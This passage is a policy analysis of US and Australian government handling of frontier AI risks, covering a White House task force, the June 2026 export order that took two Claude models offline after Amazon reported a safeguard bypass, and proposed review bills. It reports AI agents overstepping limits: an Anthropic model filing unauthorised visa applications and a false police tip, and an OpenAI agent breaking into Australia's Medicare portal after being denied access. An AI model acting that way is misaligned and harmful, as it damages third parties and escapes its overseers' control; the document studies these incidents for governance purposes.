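Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other leaders as Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. None of them runs an office in section 3's chart. The Treasury, CISA and Commerce have no representative among the leaders, and Michael, not the NSA director, represents the Pentagon. Michael also wrote the disputed risk memorandum on Anthropic, a company he must now deal with as part of the force's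 work.

The force soon faced its first challenge. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and a State official said the model had not broken into the department's systems. Philadelphia police separately said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the government in October.

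The force responded on 9 October by announcing that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. But their statement cited no law creating the duty and set no penalty. It also did not define an incident, so a company would have to guess whether an agent that filled in a single form without permission was serious enough to report.

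Clayton's later remarks made the rule look less settled. On 17 October he said people wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, eight days after its leaders had described reporting as an obligation.

In November the force tried an incentive instead. Its officials urged agencies at a White House meeting to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg report. They hoped companies would then report serious incidents more readily. This is a reasonable trade if the government would otherwise never hear of most incidents, but it could protect careless companies from the consequences of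 harm they should have prevented.

Ferguson's two roles make the trade awkward. His commission had taken steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety, while the force he helps to lead was asking agencies to treat companies more leniently if they report incidents. A company deciding whether to disclose an incident would want to know which policy he would follow.

At the same meeting, Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, discussed the pre-release tests under the June order. All three run offices that the order lists only as advisers. Their discussion suggests that the order does not fully describe who influences testing, though it does not prove that the three have taken over from the NSA, CISA and the Treasury.

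On 3 December the force met the accord's signatories and set dates. The companies agreed to create an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises. But the accord is still voluntary, and the companies choose and pay their auditors.

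### Which faults the record supports

Of the three problems, unclear responsibility has the strongest support. Suppose the government has a model for 30 days, the developer releases it, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The NSA could say it only set the threshold, the Treasury that it designed a voluntary process, and Commerce that it only gave advice. The Super Intelligence Force could blame the company's auditor. Each answer would have some basis in the documents, and because the framework is secret, outsiders could not check whether it assigns responsibility more clearly.

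No such disaster is on record, but the halt to CAISI's reports is a smaller case of the same kind. Lutnick's department runs the centre, Cairncross's office reportedly gave the instruction to stop, and months after Congress first asked about the centre, the White House had still not answered. If a single department had been responsible, it could also have refused to explain itself, but members of Congress would have known which official to press.

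The evidence for weak compromise is more ambiguous. On 4 May, the press reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release, but by 21 May the draft order made the review voluntary. Reluctant departments may have weakened it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* describes five weeks of internal debate in which the opponents of regulation had been losing, until a night of phone calls stopped the signing. That account is at least as consistent with a president changing his mind under outside pressure as with a committee agreeing only on the minimum.

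The stated reasons may have been pretexts, but this is harder to support. Burns may have been removed more because of the quarrel with Anthropic than because he was unsuitable, and Cairncross may have wanted control of CAISI's work as much as secrecy. Neither episode involved a security objection to a particular model, where a pretext would do the most damage. An outsider would have to compare how the agencies treated similar models from different companies to detect such a pretext, but the agencies' criteria and results are secret.

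The record contains little sign of deadlock. The agencies finished the framework within the 60 days the order allowed, despite their reported rivalry. They may have done so partly because products were released by default, so a disagreement alone could not hold one up.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a civilian testing office can work closely with security services without deferring to them. Like its American counterpart, it has no direct regulatory powers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

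Transformer finds that the British institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found, but none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, whose findings could be classified or missing from the documents.

Money probably explains much of the difference. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding, counting CAISI's loan. It has also avoided a year like CAISI's, in which the White House removed one director, his successor resigned and officials stopped the public reports. The British institute is also close to spies and politicians, yet developers still publish its findings, so that closeness alone doesn't explain why CAISI's public reports stopped.

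## The June 2026 export order against two Claude models

Ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary testing order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two new Claude models off the market. It acted about a day after the Treasury secretary heard of a security problem, and it skipped the formal review that State, Defense and Energy carry out when a company applies for an export licence. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the drawbacks of shared review and much better evidence about the drawbacks of bypassing it.

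### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's leading models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had mentioned the finding on a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials had encouraged him to take it to Bessent.

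Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles discussed the problem with other officials on Friday, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw the model. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information.

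At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone.

Lutnick apparently intended the models to go offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that he first called Amodei that day at Trump's direction, and that when Amodei called him that night, realising the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

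### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but two days later the talks had deadlocked. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's first changes inadequate. Officials from the Treasury, the White House science office and Cairncross's office also joined the technical discussions.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. His second letter let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention Fable.

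Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, a little over 18 days after the shutdown.

Agencies reviewed the models together only after the order. According to the US official, the heads of various agencies gradually approved Anthropic's changes. Several agencies apparently had to be satisfied before the models came back, although one department had been enough to switch them off. Similarly, removing a company from the Entity List takes more votes than adding one.

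Some of the 18 days went into engineering, so they do not measure how long the agencies took to agree. But one source told Axios that far more agencies took part than a single technical problem would seem to require. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together, and the published accounts do not show that their disagreement prolonged the shutdown.

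### Conflicting accounts of the order

Officials told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after they had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to the company replied that the White House had simply set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat. By the company side's account, officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone by about 1:15 p.m. The letter arrived roughly four hours later, which left enough time for both the appeals and the deadline.

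Accounts also differ on whether the government had approved Fable's release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Another told Politico only that officials had not objected. The second account is more plausible, because the June testing order gave no agency the power to approve a model.

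The Washington Post traced the order to an earlier quarrel over Mythos. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations that it planned to give access, and then disclosed that about 50 others already had it. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also executive chairman of Amazon, the company whose warning other reports blamed for the order.

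The Post's version would help explain why the order covered Mythos. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but this gave nothing new to organisations that already had Mythos with fewer safeguards. Concern about who those organisations were is a better reason for restricting Mythos. But officials may have included Mythos only because it shares Fable's underlying model.

### What an is-informed letter does

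BIS, the Commerce Department's export licensing office, can restrict a technology by issuing a rule for all exporters, but it usually publishes a proposal and considers comments first. It can avoid that delay by sending one company a confidential "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a named export.

BIS has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. They often precede a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The June letter was much broader, applying "to any destination worldwide", as quoted by Bloomberg (2026), and to foreigners inside the United States.

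Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of the 2018 export control law and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

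Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing that those services would use them. But it knows of no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreign person. A narrower order would have been easy to evade. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that users can readily disguise their location and do not give their nationality when they register. A Chinese agency could have opened an account that appeared to be in Canada. The worldwide order could be evaded too, since it did not stop an American from using Fable and forwarding the answers abroad.

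### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an American company gives controlled technology to a French engineer in Boston who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to France. Giving the engineer a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would probably count. Fable's ordinary users sent questions to computers that Anthropic controlled and received answers, but never the weights.

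Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not a "release" of technology, which the rule on deemed exports requires. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release if it did not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if the customer received no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been less necessary if Commerce already had that power.

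One possible reply from Commerce is that access to Fable can give away part of the technology even if the weights stay in America. A user could ask the model a huge number of questions and train a rival model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because a programmer can likewise reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules do not treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

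The other reply is that the models' answers might themselves count as technology under the export regulations. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. That would support restricting dangerous answers, but Fable also wrote essays and fixed spreadsheets. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

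Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It claimed the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). No ruling is known. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit began, so a judge may find nothing left to decide, and Commerce could use the same legal theory against another company without having defended it in court.

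### What Commerce told Congress

Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they believed section 4817 required before it could control an emerging technology. If it had not, they asked what allowed it to skip that process. They also asked which agencies had taken part in the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June, but no published reply is known.

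Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. State, Defense and Energy do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter.

Kessler's answer fits the ordinary use of these letters but does not fully answer the members' question. They were asking about a procedure that Congress may have attached to the power over emerging technologies, whatever form the restriction takes. If that procedure applied, Commerce could fall back on the military intelligence rule, but that rule concerns particular countries, so each legal ground would cover only part of what the order did.

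He also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and a White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. If officials first heard of the bypass on Thursday, they had little more than a day to examine it before the letter went out, although they could draw on tests from before Fable's release.

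The Treasury, the NSA and the White House all had a say in the order, though there was no formal review. None of the officials Politico names in the Friday discussions came from State or Energy. Defense was at least partly involved, through the NSA. A formal review would have required each department to take a position and give reasons. Informal consultation may leave no such record, which makes it harder for Congress to find out who supported the order and on what evidence.

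### Speed against proportion

Officials had a serious argument for acting quickly. Fable was already on sale, the new testing order gave nobody the power to stop it, and Amodei had not agreed to withdraw it. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. If he was right, attackers could have done irreparable damage while departments deliberated. Amazon's role also gives the warning some credibility, since the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown.

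Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, the order gave little protection against what Amazon had found, because an attacker could have switched to another model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

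Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but government testers could easily have checked it. The company also says that CAISI's researchers called both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That can be true even if CAISI rejected the first repairs, because strong safeguards may still fail against one known technique. Officials may also have feared that the method would work on more dangerous tasks than those Amazon had tried.

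The lack of explanation is harder to defend. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Withholding details from the public can keep a bypass from spreading, but the company needed them to fix it. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

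The government also treated similar models differently. Jassy had warned about all the leading companies, but only Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designation in court, received an order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which makes it less likely that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product customers were already using.

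### What an ordinary review might have changed

The full licensing procedure would have been far too slow for an emergency. Under its deadlines, a review starting on 12 June could have lasted until 21 July, and with every appeal, the case might not have reached the president until 10 September. But a review of a suspected danger does not need all those stages. In the table, the last two times come from the licensing rules and the others are rough estimates.

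| Step | Time needed | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask who needs an exemption | Hours | Mythos partners and Anthropic's foreign staff keep access |
| Test the finding on other models | Hours to a few days | No order, or the same restriction for every comparable model |
| Get a legal opinion on hosted models | Days to weeks | A narrower order or a different legal basis |
| Ordinary review by the departments | Up to 39 days | Conditions on access, supported by written reasons |
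| Every appeal up to the president | Up to 90 days | Probably little, if he had already decided |

The clearest missed opportunity was to grant the exemptions sooner. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that restricting foreign staff could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order also took Mythos from organisations that were using it to repair their own software. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and the named organisations two weeks later. If a department had asked on the first day who would lose access, it might have persuaded him to grant the exemptions immediately, without keeping Fable online any longer.

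Trade officials might also have objected that foreign customers had reason to doubt American AI systems after Washington switched one off without notice. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that the administration was promoting these systems to allies through an export programme Trump created in 2025. This objection would not have made the bypass less dangerous, but it was a reason to prefer a short, clearly explained suspension.

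A comparison with other models could have changed more. Anthropic had already made a preliminary one by the evening of the order, so the government could probably have done the same over a weekend. If that took three days and had a one in four chance of avoiding an 18-day shutdown, it would have saved an expected 4.5 days of shutdown in exchange for three more days with the model online. Waiting would then have been worthwhile unless a day online did more than one and a half times as much harm as a day offline. Sacks would have said it did, and Anthropic would have disagreed. The comparison would have provided evidence on who was right.

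More consultation might not have changed the decision. Lutnick had made the first call at the president's direction, and the other departments would probably have gone along. They also didn't need to warn him that his order would affect Americans, since he aimed to take the models offline. He was in effect using the export rules as a substitute for a power to recall unsafe models.

Slow decisions at Commerce also had causes other than the ordinary process. By July, BIS had not added a company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 according to CSIS, and Lutnick had reportedly resisted action against Megaspeed for months. Yet Commerce restricted Anthropic in about a day. The difference suggests that speed depended at least as much on what Lutnick and the president wanted as on the number of agencies involved.

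*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency with legal authority to review AI models and impose emergency remedies in proportion to the danger. Rasser answers the concern that AI companies could capture such an agency by arguing that the existing system is already vulnerable to capture, because one company's unconfirmed claim about another's product could set off a worldwide shutdown.

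A simpler safeguard would let Commerce act alone but make its order expire after seven days unless State, Defense and Energy confirmed it in writing. Officials could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but by 19 June they would have had to show three other departments why the danger was specific to Anthropic's models, or let the order lapse. The departments might well have confirmed it to please the president, but Congress could then have asked each department for its reasons.

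## Which AI decisions these problems would harm most

Commerce shut down two Claude models in about a day, but few AI decisions are that urgent. A disagreement between departments can do a lot of damage if an attack is already under way, but it does little if they have months to settle it, can correct a mistake later and have a safe default in the meantime.

### Comparing the clocks

A full CFIUS case can take 105 days, and the best AI model rarely stays the best for that long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index of overall model performance changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept first place for about seven weeks.

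One review would therefore last a little more than twice as long as the median model leads the index. If the review began on the day a model took first place, and every leader lasted seven weeks, a second model would take over on day 49 and a third on day 98, before the president had to decide. Even OpenAI's o1, which led for longer than any other model since GPT-4, held first place for only a little over three months.

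The comparison is too pessimistic about reviews. CFIUS decides on business ownership that will last for years, and it clears most cases in the first stage. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, less than the median lead.

A model can also still do harm after it loses first place on the index, which measures general performance. A model that can break into a hospital's computers in June can probably still do so in September, when two better models exist, so a late warning may still help the hospital.

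The commercial cost depends on who has to wait. If every American developer waited 105 days, their models would overtake each other in much the same order, only later. Foreign competitors would gain, and customers would wait longer for improvements. If only one company had to wait, its model might already rank two places lower by the time it went on sale.

Reviews can also overlap. If a new model takes the lead every 49 days and each review takes 105 days, agencies would be reviewing about two leading models at any time, plus any others above the threshold. They could keep up if they had enough testers, but Rasser puts CAISI's staff at only about 30.

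### Five kinds of decision

The last column of the table is a judgement, since officials have made few of these decisions so far.

| Decision | Time available | Can officials undo a mistake? | Default outcome | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | About 30 days | Partly: they can restrict a hosted model but cannot recall published weights | Release | Unclear responsibility |
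| Emergency withdrawal | Hours to days | They can reverse a needless shutdown, but not the harm from a late one | The model stays online | Deadlock if several agencies must agree, pretext if one decides |
| Choosing early-access partners | Weeks | Partly: a partner that loses access keeps what it has learned | The developer chooses | Pretext |
| Responding to an incident | Hours to days | Rarely | Nobody acts | Unclear responsibility |
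| Exporting or protecting model weights | Weeks to months for a licence, perhaps no warning of a theft | No | No export if a licence is required; against theft, only the developer's own security | Deadlock over licences, unclear responsibility for theft |

A joint decision does the least harm when a company applies for a licence to export model weights. The weights stay where they are while departments argue, so the delay mainly costs the company sales. Nobody can recover a copy after export, so a second and third opinion are probably worth the wait.

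That changes when officials have to act to stop a transfer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 23 November, after reportedly resisting for months. Theft of weights is worse still, because there is no application to set a deadline for any department.

Officials have the most room to use security as a pretext when they choose early-access partners. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says that roughly 100 organisations have been approved and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. An official could exclude a bank or a research group on security grounds to help its rival, and the excluded organisation would have no standard to appeal to. Deadlock matters less here because a few weeks without access would seldom ruin an organisation.

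Responsibility for testing before release is already unclear under the June order, and a dispute between agencies may prevent a warning from reaching the public. If Congress made the tests mandatory, weak compromises would become a bigger worry, because the agencies would have to agree on what to demand from the developer.

Deadlock would do the most damage to decisions about emergency withdrawal. Four departments could hardly have agreed on an order, let alone its exemptions, in the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had to comply in June.

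Incident response probably suffers most from unclear responsibility. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If each office assumes that another one is handling the report of a flaw, attackers could exploit it before anyone responds.

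### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, and retrieved public and non-public files. This happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Deputy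 Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

| Who | When they learned | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | Its company ran the agent |
| Services Australia | 11 September, from an email sent on 10 September | Ran the portal |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | Digital intelligence and help with cyberattacks |
| Office of the minister for government services | 17 September | Oversaw Services Australia |
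| Prime minister's office, National Cyber Security Coordinator, AI Safety Institute | 19 September | Led or advised on the wider response |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the intrusion and another four to report it. It attributed those four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because the company had found the case while reviewing billions of agent runs. But it could have told Services Australia that it suspected a flaw and sent the details later. HeadTopics reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach, but does not say whether Altman knew of it by then.

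OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to report. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. OpenAI's own rules also allowed for delay. On 16 September it published reports on six other incidents but left this one out. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the company puts cases affecting a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track".

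Services Australia had the clearest duty to act, because it owned the portal. OpenAI's email reached an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it on a Friday afternoon, began to validate it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. They took the portal offline that evening, more than five days after the email arrived. The Signals Directorate learned of the case only on Tuesday afternoon, so it could not have sped up the earlier steps.

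The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body inside the industry department, became involved only because a ministerial adviser thought of it. On 19 September the adviser texted Garrett McDonald, Services Australia's head of information security, to ask whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on closing the security hole. The adviser suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

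McDonald's priorities made sense for a cyber incident. But the intrusion was also evidence about the model, which had kept going after the website denied it access. The same model might do this to other websites, and the institute was the part of the government best placed to ask OpenAI about that. The messages suggest nobody was responsible for telling the institute about the intrusion.

The split between civilian and security agencies explains little of the delay, which arose mostly between OpenAI and the government. The prime minister's office heard of the intrusion about 13 weeks after it happened, and 12 of those weeks had passed before OpenAI sent its email.

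Responsibility remained unclear afterwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said the government would consider referring the case to the police. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then, OpenAI, at least two agencies and several ministers knew what had happened. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation doesn't show that.

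The prime minister's department then reviewed the government's arrangements with the help of five other bodies, including Services Australia and the Signals Directorate, whose own handling was part of what it reviewed. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations in November but did not publish the findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review found anyone at fault.

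One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty to report and sets no start date. Albanese plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require reports and set up an AI regulator. A legal deadline would have helped with the four weeks OpenAI spent checking, but not with the eight weeks before it noticed anything.

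### When a slower decision is worth the wait

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off between delay and mistakes. An agency suspects that a model already on sale is dangerous. If it decides alone, it takes one day and is wrong 20% of the time. If four departments decide together, they take ten days but are wrong only 8% of the time. A wrong decision causes 100 units of harm, and each day without a decision causes another *d* units.

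The expected loss is 20 + *d* if the single agency decides and 8 + 10*d* if the decision is joint. These are equal when *d* is about 1.3, so the departments should decide together if *d* is lower and the agency should decide alone if it is higher.

A government can also combine the two approaches. The agency acts after one day, and the departments confirm or reverse its decision by day ten. If a wrong first decision does 2 units of harm a day for the nine days in between, the average harm rises by 3.6 units, to a total of 11.6 + *d*.

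| Cost of each undecided day | One agency | Joint decision | One agency, then joint review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 38.0 | 14.6 |

An export of weights resembles the first row, because little happens while the departments deliberate. An attack in progress resembles the last row. The combined procedure does well in all three rows, but only because the example assumes that the departments actually reconsider what the agency has done. If they just approve it, they correct none of the agency's mistakes and the combined procedure loses its advantage.

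Whether a joint decision is worth waiting for also depends on how much the extra departments know. If they all read the same report and are still wrong 18% of the time, waiting for them is worthwhile only when the harm from each undecided day, *d*, is below about 0.2. Waiting is also harder to justify when a decision is easy to reverse. If a mistake does 10 units of harm instead of 100, the original four departments are worth waiting for only when *d* is below about 0.13.

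### Who would decide under current bills

Members of Congress have proposed giving several different officials the power to stop a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys most of the bills.

| Proposal | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce secretary, by emergency order | The model stays available |
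| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | The system keeps running |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce writes the rules, and the NSA reviews each model | The developer may release the model after the deadline |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A federal agency that does not exist yet | Advanced development stays paused |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The model stays available |

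If the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both passed, two secretaries could shut down the same system. After a disaster, each could say they had expected the other to act. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would add a testing process led by NIST. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another Senate draft, which would also override state AI laws.

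Anthropic's draft is the most restrictive about who may act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico, that the draft would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model. Commerce would have to persuade a judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The narrow bypass that set off the 18-day shutdown would probably not have met that threshold, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in the wording. Requiring a judge's approval would still help prevent suspensions made on a pretext, if the judge could see the classified evidence. Charlie Bullock of the think tank Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

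None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Congress also divides authority much as the executive does. Some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

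### A lead agency with a deadline

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make a single agency, the NSA, responsible for reviewing AI models within a fixed time. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for each model and could take another 30. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, which would close a gap in the June order. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

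Difficult cases take longest, so an overworked NSA might miss the deadline on the models that most need a review. De Mooy, who also favours release by default, would let officials keep a restriction in place after the deadline if they named a legal power and gave their reasons. But this works only if a suitable power exists, and the June dispute showed that the export rules are a doubtful basis for such restrictions. Such a deadline therefore needs a clear emergency power alongside it.

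The bill might also make reviews too strict. The NSA has more to fear from an attack than from a lost sale, and Commerce would write the rules but apparently have no vote on individual models.

### A temporary hold

Rasser proposes that the government review an acute threat within 72 hours and then issue a temporary emergency order, which would lapse unless officials completed, within 30 days, a written determination justifying it.

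Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough for officials, who would only have to check one specific claim against results they already held from the pre-release review. That is plausible for a bypass like the one Amazon reported, but less so for a kind of attack that the earlier tests did not cover.

Officials might also renew a hold out of habit. To prevent this, Congress could require a second department or a judge to approve each renewal. One reason to prefer a judge is that a second department might refuse approval because of an unrelated dispute, allowing a harmful model to return.

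### Written reasons and recorded dissents

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release with conditions, with a written explanation and a way for the developer to appeal to another authority. If the departments also had to record who disagreed and why, Congress could later find out which of them had seen a danger.

Security officials may reply that written reasons help attackers. De Mooy would classify the technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She points to export controls on encryption, where the government long published the key lengths that made a product subject to control but kept its assessment methods secret. An AI threshold is harder to publish in this way. The computing power used in training is easy to measure beforehand, but later training can make a model more dangerous without using much more computing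 power. She would therefore use a published number only to decide which models to examine.

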